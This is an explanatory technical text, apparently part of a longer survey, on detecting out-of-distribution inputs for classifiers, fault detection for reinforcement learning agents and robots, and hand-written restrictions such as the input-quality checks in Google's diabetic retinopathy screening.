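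Li and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, because fewer solutions fit the data, even though an aeroplane remains just as unfamiliar to a cat-and-dog classifier. They tested this with a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that averaged over many plausible sets of last-layer weights. With more training data, it got worse at detecting objects outside these classes, and its performance approached that of a single set of weights. This is only partial evidence against ensembles, because all the weight sets shared the same features, whereas separately trained networks can learn different ones.

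In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to tell apart. Jaeger and colleagues ran each image through a network 50 times with random units switched off, a substitute for an ensemble that takes less computation. They expected disagreement between the runs to be the better warning on unfamiliar classes and average entropy to be the better one on familiar data. Average entropy was generally better on familiar data, but disagreement had no such advantage on unfamiliar classes.

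### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure about a set of unfamiliar examples, minimises this quantity:

average of −log p(correct class) over normal examples + α · average of −(1/K) · (log p_1 + … + log p_K) over outliers

where K is the number of classes and α sets how much the outliers count. The outlier term is smallest when every class gets a probability of 1/K.

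Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way, using a separate collection of photographs as outliers. It became better at detecting most of the new classes they tried, but not handwritten digits, which look little like the outliers. Its accuracy fell on ordinary test images, and fell by more than 10% under covariate shift. A classifier trained to be unsure about a wide range of images can also become unsure about a known object that looks odd, such as the dog in a raincoat.

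The loss of accuracy may depend on the method and the task. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) compared six detection methods on photographs of plant diseases. The best was energy-based fine-tuning, a related approach that adjusts a trained network so that energy separates familiar from unfamiliar images. It improved detection without lowering accuracy on familiar images. This is encouraging, but Li and colleagues found the largest losses on shifted images of known classes.

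### Adding an "unknown" class

Engineers can also add an "unknown" class to a classifier and train it on examples of things outside the other classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the unknown class because they resemble cups, but it did not reliably do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

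Image-text models such as CLIP can use a list of unknown labels without any new training. The software measures how well an image matches each known and unknown label, then computes

(total match with known labels) / (total match with known labels + total match with unknown labels)

and flags the image if this share is low. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested how much the choice of unknown labels matters. They used 655 photographs from ImageNet's own validation set whose labels are wrong because the objects belong to none of the thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, labelled as an electric ray. The table gives results for SigLIP2-g, one of the strongest models tested.

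| Unknown labels | Unfamiliar images that passed (FPR95) |
|---|---|
| None (best score using known labels only) | 71.8% |
| 5,000 general words from a dictionary database | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 near relatives of the known classes, suggested by a language model | 51.3% |
| The correct labels of the test images | 6.0% |

The last row shows that the model's features contain enough information to separate these images from the known classes, but it is not a usable detector because nobody has the correct labels in advance. The general words helped little because the method selects words that are far from every known class, which probably leaves out the barb. A trained unknown class has the same limitation, since it works only if engineers anticipate roughly which inputs will turn up.

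### Density models

A density model learns how common each kind of input is, p(x), without using labels. A detector can flag inputs with a low p(x) as unfamiliar, but it can miss some. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019) that density models can give images from a different dataset a higher likelihood than images from their own training data.

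*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists results for a diffusion model (the kind used to generate pictures) trained on CIFAR-10. Its likelihood separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.091, so a random house number got a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 image about 91% of the time.

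Barkley and colleagues explain this by the difference between the most likely point and a typical one. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The most likely image is all zeros, but practically every image actually drawn lies between 53 and 58 units away from it. Each image at that distance is far less likely than the all-zero image, but there are so many of them that together they account for nearly all the probability. A plain grey picture can therefore get a very high likelihood and still look nothing like the training data.

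A detector can check whether an input is typical instead of likely. One such test, also listed by Barkley and colleagues, had an AUROC of 0.870 on the house numbers but only 0.548 on CIFAR-100, whose images look much more like CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues add that whether an input counts as typical depends on what one measures. In the example above, the all-zero image has an extremely unusual distance from the centre, but the average of its numbers is zero, a typical value. An image with 1 everywhere has a typical distance but a very unusual average.

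Their deeper objection is that detection depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), and a density model supplies only the denominator. In their example, normal inputs are single numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar inputs come from an equally wide curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the normal data flags numbers far from 0 on either side and gets an AUROC of about 0.855. A terrible model centred far to the left flags only large numbers and gets 0.921. It does better because it doesn't flag numbers like −2, which are unusual but almost certainly normal. Recognising them as normal requires knowing where the unfamiliar inputs lie.

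A good density model may also capture details that don't matter for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues imagine equal numbers of cats and dogs, with ten breeds of cat and a thousand of dog. If the model learns how common each breed is, any given dog looks about a hundred times as rare as any given cat, although both are normal.

### Broad pre-training and current benchmarks

Broad pre-training gives a detector more features to use. Barkley and colleagues used unchanged networks from DINOv3, a family of image networks that learn from unlabelled images. Their detector used a simplified Mahalanobis distance, with one average for all the normal data instead of one per class. The table gives its AUROC on two difficult comparisons. NINCO is a collection of images of objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes, which its makers checked by hand for images that did belong to those classes.

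| Network | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 200 ImageNet classes against NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.864 | 0.700 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.923 | 0.800 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.970 | 0.908 |

The choice of detector also mattered less with the larger networks. On the ImageNet tests, the average gap between this detector and a more elaborate one fell from 0.093 with the small network to 0.005 with the large one. Detection also improved with size in the Qwen3 language models, where the AUROC for spotting user requests outside a fixed list of topics rose from 0.856 with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.903 with 4 billion.

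The gains are substantial, and Li and colleagues also recommend broad pre-training. But the gains are likely to be smaller for things that were also missing from pre-training, such as a new kind of vehicle.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors on EVA02-L, the most accurate of the classifiers they tested. The table shows the best result for each of several collections.

| Unfamiliar images | Best detector | FPR95 |
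|---|---|---|
| Plants | ViM | 1.2% |
| NINCO | Mahalanobis++ | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | NECO | 18.8% |
| Textures | Mahalanobis++ | 21.2% |
| Mislabelled ImageNet photographs | Mahalanobis++ | 65.0% |

The results in the first four rows are far better than the averages from Li and colleagues, but they somewhat overstate how well detectors would work in practice. Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector after seeing the results, while an engineer has to choose one beforehand. EVA02-L was also trained on the larger version of ImageNet from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn.

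The images in the last row are an unusually hard test. People mistook these objects for members of the known classes when building ImageNet, and more than half of the images show a close relative of the labelled class, such as a different breed. Most products will receive easier inputs, but a mushroom or pill identifier could well encounter close relatives of its known classes, and users have the most trouble spotting a wrong label on those inputs.

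With weaker networks, the choice of detector matters a great deal. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that with ResNet-50, an older ImageNet classifier, 74% of plant photographs passed a Mahalanobis detector and 43% passed a detector based on plain confidence. On textures the order reversed, and 43% passed the Mahalanobis detector while 61% passed the confidence detector. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared detectors on 56 models and found that the particular pairing of model and detector accounted for more than 20% of the variation in performance, so a result for one network is weak evidence about another.

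### The electronic nose

A network's features can clearly show that an input is unfamiliar even when its confidence does not. Siwek, Grzywacz and Tran (2026), in *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles*, used an electronic nose, an array of gas sensors, to identify microbes that rot the roots of oak seedlings. They left out one of five pathogens at a time, trained a small network on the other four and an uninfected control, and tested whether various scores could detect the omitted pathogen.

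Softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 0.567, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. For two of the pathogens it was below 0.5, so the network was generally more confident about the unknown microbe than about the known ones. The energy score did worse, at 0.380. But the Mahalanobis distance, computed from five numbers taken just before the same network's last layer, reached 0.971. At a 5% false alarm rate, it detected 87.3% of the unknown samples.

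The network had evidently separated the new smells from the known ones, but its output layer discarded the difference. If a network instead computes the same features for dogs and cats, no score can tell them apart. An engineer can't determine from normal data alone which case applies.

Siwek and colleagues then tried a public dataset of gas readings collected over three years, during which the sensors drifted. The Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.628, below softmax confidence at 0.680. Averaging the probabilities of the network and a second type of classifier did best, at 0.768. The Mahalanobis distance may have done poorly because drift moved the known gases away from the averages computed in training, making them look new too, but the researchers did not test this.

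Siwek and colleagues had only five pathogens and six gases, and none of the differences they tested were statistically significant. Many of the pathogen readings also came from the same jars, and the researchers could not make sure that training and test readings came from different cultures. The 0.971 figure may therefore be too high for a new batch of seedlings.

### Scoring the classifier and detector together

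Jaeger and colleagues argue that researchers should score the classifier and detector as one system, because operators need to know whether an answer is wrong. Suppose system A mislabels 20 of 100 images and flags 15 of the errors, while system B mislabels 5 and flags 2. A's detector catches 75% of the errors, compared with 40% for B's, but A has five silent failures and B has only three.

They recommend an existing measure called the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To compute it, one ranks the inputs from most to least trusted, accepts them one at a time, and averages the error rates among the accepted inputs after each step. For example, if four answers are, in order of trust, right, right, wrong and right, the error rate is 0 after one answer, 0 after two, 1/3 after three and 1/4 after four, for an average of 0.146. Moving the wrong answer to the end of the ranking lowers the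 average to 0.063, and correcting it lowers the average to 0. A lower score is better, and it can come from a better classifier or a better ranking.

Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from four research fields on familiar images, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. None of the methods they took from the literature beat simple softmax baselines across the whole range. Methods designed for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection outperformed the others mainly on new classes unrelated to the task.

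In tests of a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the better method for deciding which answers to accept depended on how the inputs differed from the training data. In one test, the classifier learned broad groups of classes with one class left out of each group, then had to assign images of the missing classes to the right groups. The average error rate among accepted answers was 7.0% with softmax confidence and 15.8% with the Mahalanobis distance. Images of a missing class have unusual features, but the classifier can often still name their group, so rejecting them discards correct answers. When the unfamiliar images came from a different dataset with its own classes, the Mahalanobis distance did better, with an error rate of 22.2% compared with 25.5% for softmax confidence.

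These experiments date from 2022, but recent work supports plain confidence for catching ordinary errors. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested a score that makes six mild changes to an image, such as a rotation or blur, and measures how much the prediction changes. On clean images, the score caught errors less well than confidence did in every family of models. For one family, its AUROC was 0.057 lower and it needed 8 to 15 times as much computing power.

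Kalita and Singh explain why the extra work adds so little. They proved that a change to an image can alter its label only if the gap between the top two logits is small compared with how far the change moves the logits. The gap is already available from the original image, and among images with similar gaps, the logits moved about as far for right answers as for wrong ones. The check was more useful when confidence was misleading. It separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence, although an attacker who knew about the check could evade it with a much lower success rate.

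### False alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, nearly all alarms can be false, as in the earlier example with an FPR95 of 30%. The table gives the full count for a weaker detector on 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. The detector catches 40% of the OOD inputs and raises false alarms on 5% of the normal ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
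| OOD inputs | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Normal inputs | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,035 | 94,965 | 100,000 |

Only 40 of the 5,035 alarms are real. Checking them all at a minute each takes 84 hours, and the detector still misses 60 OOD inputs. Reviewers who find nothing wrong more than 99% of the time may also stop looking carefully.

Even if the detector caught all 100, it would still raise 4,995 false alarms, and only one alarm in 51 would be real. Lowering the false alarm rate helps much more. If the detector still caught 40% of the unfamiliar inputs but raised false alarms on only about 0.04% of normal inputs, half of its alarms would be real.

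Siwek and colleagues reduced false alarms by requiring two different detectors to agree. The false alarm rate fell from about 5% to 0.8%, but the share of unknown samples caught also fell, from 87.3% to 66.8%. With the same 100,000 inputs, that would mean 67 real alarms and about 800 false ones, instead of 87 real and about 5,000 false. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful it is to miss 20 more unfamiliar inputs.

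An alarm is more likely to be real when unfamiliar inputs are common. If 10,000 of the 100,000 inputs were OOD, the original detector would raise 4,000 real alarms and 4,500 false ones. False alarms also matter less if the response is easy, such as asking the user to take another photograph.

Some false alarms may be useful because they flag normal inputs that the classifier got wrong. If the classifier mislabels 2% of normal inputs, it makes about 2,000 such mistakes, twenty times the number of OOD inputs. Suppose the detector uses confidence as its score, and the 4,995 normal inputs it flags include half of those mistakes. Then about 1,040 of the 5,035 alarms, or roughly one in five, are for wrong answers. A detector that recognises OOD inputs better but misses ordinary mistakes could easily prevent fewer silent failures.

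## Detecting unfamiliar conditions for reinforcement learning agents

A detector for a classifier scores one input at a time. This is not enough for an agent, because every observation may look normal while the environment no longer responds to the agent's actions as it did in training. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) treated detecting such changes as a separate problem and used prediction errors to look for them.

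Delayed sensor readings can mislead an agent even when each reading looks ordinary. Suppose a spacecraft is descending at 2 metres per second, and firing its engine slows it by 0.5 metres per second at each step. If its sensors start reporting everything three steps late, the speed reading stays at 2 for three steps longer than it should after the agent fires the engine. The agent may then brake for too long. Checking each reading on its own would not reveal the fault, because 2 is a normal speed. The fault shows up in the transition, meaning the combination of a state, an action and the state that follows.

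### Predicting the next state

The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Haider and colleagues proposed in 2023, scores transitions. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested a version that works as follows:

1. Engineers record the agent under normal conditions and train several networks on the recordings. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a range of likely next states, in the form of a bell curve.
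2. During use, the detector draws several samples from each network's range.
3. It measures the squared distance from each sample to the state that actually followed, and keeps the smallest distance as its score.
4. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than any it gave on a separate set of normal transitions.

In symbols, the score at step t is

z_t = the smallest value, over all samples ŝ, of |s_(t+1) − ŝ|²

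where s_(t+1) is the state that followed. Suppose the samples for a single reading are 4.8, 5.1, 5.3 and 6.0. If the next reading is 5.2, the score is 0.01. If it is 7.0, the score is 1.

Taking the smallest error prevents false alarms when several outcomes are normal. For example, a lander that touches down on one leg may tip either way. The average prediction would be far from both outcomes, but a few samples will probably cover both. However, a fault hardly raises the score if its effects stay within the range of the samples.

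In the delayed-sensor example, the networks predict a speed of 1.5 but the reading is still 2, so the score rises. The score rises only while the speed is changing, because during a steady descent old readings change from step to step exactly as fresh ones would.

### What other detectors measure

Several detectors use only the agent's state. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state lies from the normal average, as it does for a classifier's features, and a kernel density estimate measures how rare the state is. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a state and rebuilds it. A poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar state, although a flexible autoencoder may rebuild strange states well too. If the readings are delayed, all three detectors receive states the lander was in a moment ago.

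Like PEDM, ensemble disagreement uses several networks to predict the next state, but it scores how much their predictions differ from one another, without comparing them with the actual next state. If the lander's engine loses half its thrust, the networks can all make the same wrong prediction. The score may rise only after the fault has carried the lander into unfamiliar states.

The cumulative sum detector (CUSUM) keeps a running total of small deviations:

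g_t = max(0, g_(t−1) + e_t − ν − k)

where e_t is the deviation at step t, ν is its normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. With ν = 1 and k = 0.2, a deviation that stays at 1.5 adds 0.3 per step, so the total passes 2.5 after nine steps. This suits small changes that last. A single spike soon drains away.

Mittag and colleagues also included two detectors that track behaviour over time. One summarises a sliding window of recent readings with statistics such as their average, spread and slope. The other, a Lyapunov detector, measures how quickly the agent's path moves away from the most similar normal path.

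### Nine faults on a lunar lander

The agent in OOD-RL-Bench lands a simulated spacecraft. At each step it receives eight numbers, including its position, speed and tilt, and fires one of three engines or none. Mittag and colleagues fitted the eight detectors to 30 normal flights and tested them on 20 flights for each of nine faults. Flights lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault always began at step 166. The table gives the best detector for each fault and its average delay before the first alarm. A delay of 334 steps means that the detector never raised an alarm.

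| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero at random | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Some readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| All readings shift and vary more | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Engine command gets stuck | Density estimate | 0.919 | 45.3 |
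| Every movement too large | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Movements gradually become too large | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Readings delayed | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Movements too large only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |

PEDM had the best average AUROC over the nine faults, 0.874, followed by window statistics at 0.839.

The faults in the first four rows distort the readings themselves, so they are easy to detect. A stuck engine command is a fault in the response to actions, yet the density estimate detected it best. Mittag and colleagues explain that the fault soon put the lander in unusual states, which the detector picked up.

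The score of 0.636 in the last row probably understates how well PEDM recognises a bad transition. The benchmark counts every step after the fault begins as abnormal, including those on which the main engine is off and the lander moves normally. If the main engine fired on 30% of steps, a detector that recognised all of them would still have an AUROC of only about 0.65, because it could only guess on the rest.

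The delay test has a different weakness. The researchers put old readings into recordings of normal flights, so the agent never flew with them. A real delay would probably make the agent fly worse, which could make the fault easier to detect, though perhaps only once the lander was in trouble.

The results also depend on how severe the researchers made each fault. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when every movement was 15% too large, and it reached 0.927 only when movements were 2.2 times their normal size.

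### Comparing scores at the same time step

Testing a detector by comparing its scores before and after a fault begins can make a useless detector look perfect. For example, if a detector's score is the number of steps since the flight began and the fault begins at step 166, every score after that step is higher than every score before it, so the detector's AUROC is 1.

Real detectors can have a milder version of this problem, because a descent looks different from a landing even when nothing is wrong. When Mittag and colleagues labeled step 166 of normal flights as the start of a fault, the Lyapunov detector separated the later steps from the earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.812.

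For each faulty flight, they therefore ran a normal flight from the same starting conditions and compared the scores over the same steps. The step counter gives identical scores in both flights, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. The Lyapunov detector's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539, so nearly all of its apparent ability to detect faults came from the passage of time. PEDM's AUROC fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

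### Forward and backward predictions

OOD-RL-Bench covers one small simulated task and one trained agent, and the detectors scored each flight after it had ended. Its ranking of detectors is therefore weak evidence of how well they would work on other systems, such as a robot with cameras. In November 2026, the same researchers, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, published a broader test, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, which compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained agents for each task.

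Their new detector, ACTI, uses two networks. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other works backwards, predicting the earlier state from the later one and the action. The detector computes how likely each network considers the transition and takes the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

i_t = log q_f(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t) − log q_r(s_t | s_(t+1), a_t)

where q_f is the forward network's probability density and q_r is the backward network's. The idea was that some transitions are hard to predict in both directions even when nothing is wrong, and that subtracting would cancel this shared difficulty. The detector then measures how far i_t lies from its normal value at that step of the task, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

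ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958 compared with 0.917 for PEDM, and scored each transition in less than a hundredth of the time PEDM took. But a version with only the forward network had an AUROC that was not significantly different, did slightly better on another measure of accuracy, and raised alarms about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version. Most of the improvement they could trace came from averaging over several steps, with smaller gains from adjusting for the step of the task and from including the action.

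The average of 0.958 covers only four faults, because the others did not meet the researchers' conditions in all six tasks. Three of the four were among the easiest to detect in the earlier benchmark, which helps explain why adding the action to the networks raised the average AUROC by only 0.01. Actions are clearly useful for detecting delayed readings on the lunar lander, where ACTI scored 0.517 without them, barely better than guessing, and about 0.68 with them. Delayed readings are still hard to detect, and PEDM scored only 0.733 on them.

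### Two numbers per window

A detector can also be much simpler. DEEDEE, which Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) introduced in *DEEDEE*, computes two numbers from the last ten values of each reading. One is their average. The other is the similarity between the latest value and the earlier ones:

1.5 · e^(−d/σ²)

where d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and the others, and σ sets the sensitivity. Suppose nine values are 1, the latest is 2 and σ is 3. The average rises only from 1 to 1.1, but the similarity falls from 1.5 to 0.55. For each reading, an isolation forest then scores how easily random splits of the data separate this pair of numbers from normal ones, and DEEDEE averages the scores over all the readings.

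Training DEEDEE took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER, an earlier detector that computes 794 statistics per window. DEEDEE did better than PEDM in 23 of 24 tests with noise that carried over from one step to the next. It did less well in the tests of changed physics. The table shows the AUROC for severe faults in Reacher, a simulated robot arm.

| Severe fault | PEDM | DEEDEE |
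|---|---|---|
| Commands multiplied by a factor | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Random noise in commands | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Constant error in commands | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Changed body mass | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Outside force | 0.98 | 0.65 |

DEEDEE does not use the agent's actions, which probably explains the large gaps on the three command faults. It would presumably also detect delayed readings poorly, since a window of old readings has a normal average and shape. Aljaafari and colleagues compared scores before and after each fault began, without matching time steps, so some of the figures for both detectors may be too high.

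### A guaranteed detection rate

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) set their detector's threshold using only normal data, but still offer a guarantee about the share of unfamiliar transitions it will catch.

Prashant and colleagues train five autoencoders to reconstruct the next state, given the current one, and record their errors on transitions from the training environment. They sort these errors from smallest to largest and set the threshold at a fraction δ of the way up the list. The detector raises an alarm if all five errors on a new transition reach the threshold. They say this guarantees that it detects a share 1 − δ of unfamiliar transitions.

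The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because flagging 95% of steps at random would achieve the same 95% detection rate. With 1,000 recorded errors and δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 50th smallest error. About 95% of normal errors are at least that large, so a single autoencoder flags about 95% of normal transitions. The guarantee that it catches 95% of unfamiliar transitions assumes that their errors are generally no smaller than normal errors.

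Requiring all five autoencoders to agree reduces false alarms, but it can also reduce detections. If each independently flagged 95% of unfamiliar transitions, all five would flag only 77% of them.

Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate comes with a high false alarm rate. They assume that the recorded errors are numerous and representative of training, and they approximate the possible next states with bell curves. The detector's measured performance is better evidence of its value than the guarantee. In four simulated tasks with altered physics or disturbed actions, its AUROC ranged from 0.733 to 0.814, compared with 0.648 to 0.799 for PEDM.

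### Detection delay

An alarm helps only if there is still time to act on it. Uber's test car in Tempe sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact, when the operator could do almost nothing. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, defines lead time as the interval between the alarm and the failure, which must cover both the switch to another controller and the corrective action. Old sensor readings and slow detectors shorten it. If a robot arm takes ten steps per second and will hit something four seconds after a fault, a detector with a delay of 50 steps raises its alarm one second after the collision.

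AUROC measures only ranking, not delay. The next table gives both for the lunar lander, averaged over the nine faults.

| Detector | AUROC | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 271.9 |
| Window statistics | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Density estimate | 0.730 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov | 0.539 | 261.6 |
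| CUSUM | 0.495 | 145.5 |

PEDM was best at ranking abnormal transitions above normal ones, but it took the longest to raise an alarm because its threshold was the highest score on normal data. Most abnormal transitions scored above their normal counterparts but below this threshold. When every movement was too large, window statistics had nearly the same AUROC as PEDM, 0.899, and raised an alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM.

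PEDM's average delay in the six-task study was only 12.5 steps, but that study used different faults and a different threshold, which flagged 5% of normal steps. At that rate, a robot that takes ten steps per second would average one false alarm every two seconds.

Frequent false alarms can also make a detector look fast. If a detector flags 5% of normal steps at random, its first alarm comes after about 20 steps on average, even without a fault. In practice, false alarms cluster, and some detectors with the same 5% rate took more than 100 steps to respond to a fault. A detector's delay is informative only when compared with the time it takes to raise an alarm when there is no fault.

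### Failure detectors for robots

Detectors for robot policies often aim to predict that an attempt will fail, whatever the cause. FIPER, from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), raises an alarm only if the observations look unfamiliar and the policy's planned actions are also highly uncertain. Requiring both should avoid alarms about strange-looking scenes the robot can handle. FIPER sets its thresholds using successful attempts, so it needs no examples of failure.

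Differences in how long attempts last can also distort the evaluation of these detectors. A successful attempt usually ends when the robot finishes, while a failed one continues until a time limit. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared FIPER with a clock that raised an alarm when an attempt had lasted unusually long. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. On a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, the clock scored 0.971 and FIPER scored 0.712.

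The clock is still not a useful warning, because it flags failures only after most of the attempt's time has passed. On a measure that gives less credit to late alarms, it was never significantly better than FIPER. Li, Fan and colleagues also checked the attempts still running a quarter of the way through each task, when a clock can do no better than chance. FIPER's balanced accuracy at that point was between 0.53 and 0.67 on the four tasks with enough data, so it gave a little early warning.

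Other detectors look for earlier signs of failure. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the robot's planned movements, measuring how large they are and how much each plan differs from the one before. It often raised an alarm before the failure was visible, but a policy that smoothly carries out the wrong task may not show these signs. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts the consequences of a proposed action and estimates the risk before the robot carries it out.

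Early results from physical robots are encouraging. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a detector that reads a policy's internal features caught 8 of 11 failures on a task with a stove and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. Its median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the robot. Its AUROC was 0.84, but with so few attempts the 95% interval ran from 0.64 to 1.

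Even an early alarm is useful only if some response would improve the outcome. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by restarting simulated robots from saved moments in failed attempts. For OpenVLA-OFT on the LIBERO-Plus tasks, only 14 of 66 failures contained a moment from which simply continuing had at least an estimated 50% chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, let go of the object if necessary and drew back, raised this to 34. With other policies and tasks, the same script sometimes made recovery less likely.

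Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated when it is worth stopping an attempt and starting again. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts will fail, stopping a doomed attempt at once saves one minute, and stopping a good one wastes three. A detector that immediately catches all 10 failures saves 10 minutes, but if it also stops more than 3.7% of the 90 good attempts, it wastes more time than it saves. Using savings and losses based on their simulations, they put this limit at 2.0% to 3.3%, and none of the real detectors in their main comparison did better than never intervening.

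That calculation counts only time, and every failure in the data was an attempt that timed out. If a failure could injure someone or break the robot, preventing it would be worth far more than a minute, and a much higher rate of false alarms could be acceptable.

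## Hand-written limits on outputs, actions and use

An alarm prevents harm only if it leads to a response, which engineers usually choose in advance. They can also set limits that need no alarm, such as keeping a system away from places where they expect it to fail. Both are restrictions, meaning hand-written limits on what a system may output, do or be used for. Google's removal of the "gorilla" label is a simple example. The table sorts the main types of restriction by where they act.

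| Restriction | Trigger | Response | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing poor inputs | Quality score below a threshold | Ask for a new input or send the case elsewhere | Blur, darkness, missing data | Clear inputs of an unfamiliar kind |
| Sending outputs to a person | Low confidence, or an output that would be costly if wrong | A person confirms, corrects or cancels it | Doubtful answers and false alarms | Confident errors that never reach the person |
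| Overriding actions | A measurement or proposed action that breaks a safety rule | A fixed, safer action replaces the agent's choice | Foreseen dangers, whatever the agent has learned | Dangers without a rule, or hidden by a wrong measurement |
| Limiting where a system is used | Place, time, weather or type of case outside an approved range | The system stays off | Every failure outside the range | Unfamiliar events inside it |

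### Refusing poor inputs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if doctors find it late. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, and clinics could wait ten weeks for a specialist to read a photograph of an eye. Google Health built a classifier that could in principle read one in ten minutes, and it was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory. The software rejected any photograph below a set quality.

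For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the system in 11 Thai clinics. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed no disease, and some spent time retaking or editing it. Editing is worrying because it might get a photograph past the check without restoring the missing detail.

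Refusing the images was reasonable, because a dark patch can hide a damaged blood vessel and a classifier that can only output grades of disease would grade the eye anyway. Most of the harm came from the automatic referral that followed. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that the team changed the referral rule during the study. Eye specialists began to review the rejected images alongside the patients' records, and referred only the patients who needed it.

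Later studies compared such checks with human graders. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated Google's system in southern India. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) tested another company's system at a health centre in Punjab. A review, *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), provides a third comparison.

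| Study | Unreadable according to the software | Unreadable according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Southern India | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| Study cited in the review | 36% | 16% |
| Punjab | 0.6% | 7.3% |

In southern India, the software refused 947 of 4,537 photographs and the graders refused 596, so at least 351 of the photographs the software refused were readable. Google had set the threshold high to protect the accuracy of the grades. Every patient with severe disease whose photographs were readable got a referral. But the software refused 32.5% of photographs of people over 60, compared with 14.9% for younger people, possibly because older people more often have cataracts and pupils that do not open fully.

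By contrast, the Punjab system's check was too lenient. Graders could not read 50 of 686 eyes, but the software flagged only four of those. It graded the other 46, including all 21 of the unreadable eyes that had cataracts. Nobody at the clinic would have known about these failures without the graders, whereas an overly strict check produces complaints.

Strict rules can still leave patients undiagnosed. The Punjab clinic referred 64 people to an ophthalmologist, and Duggal and colleagues could confirm that only nine went. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. Those patients had been told they might have eye disease, and someone whose only problem was a blurry photograph has less reason to make the trip.

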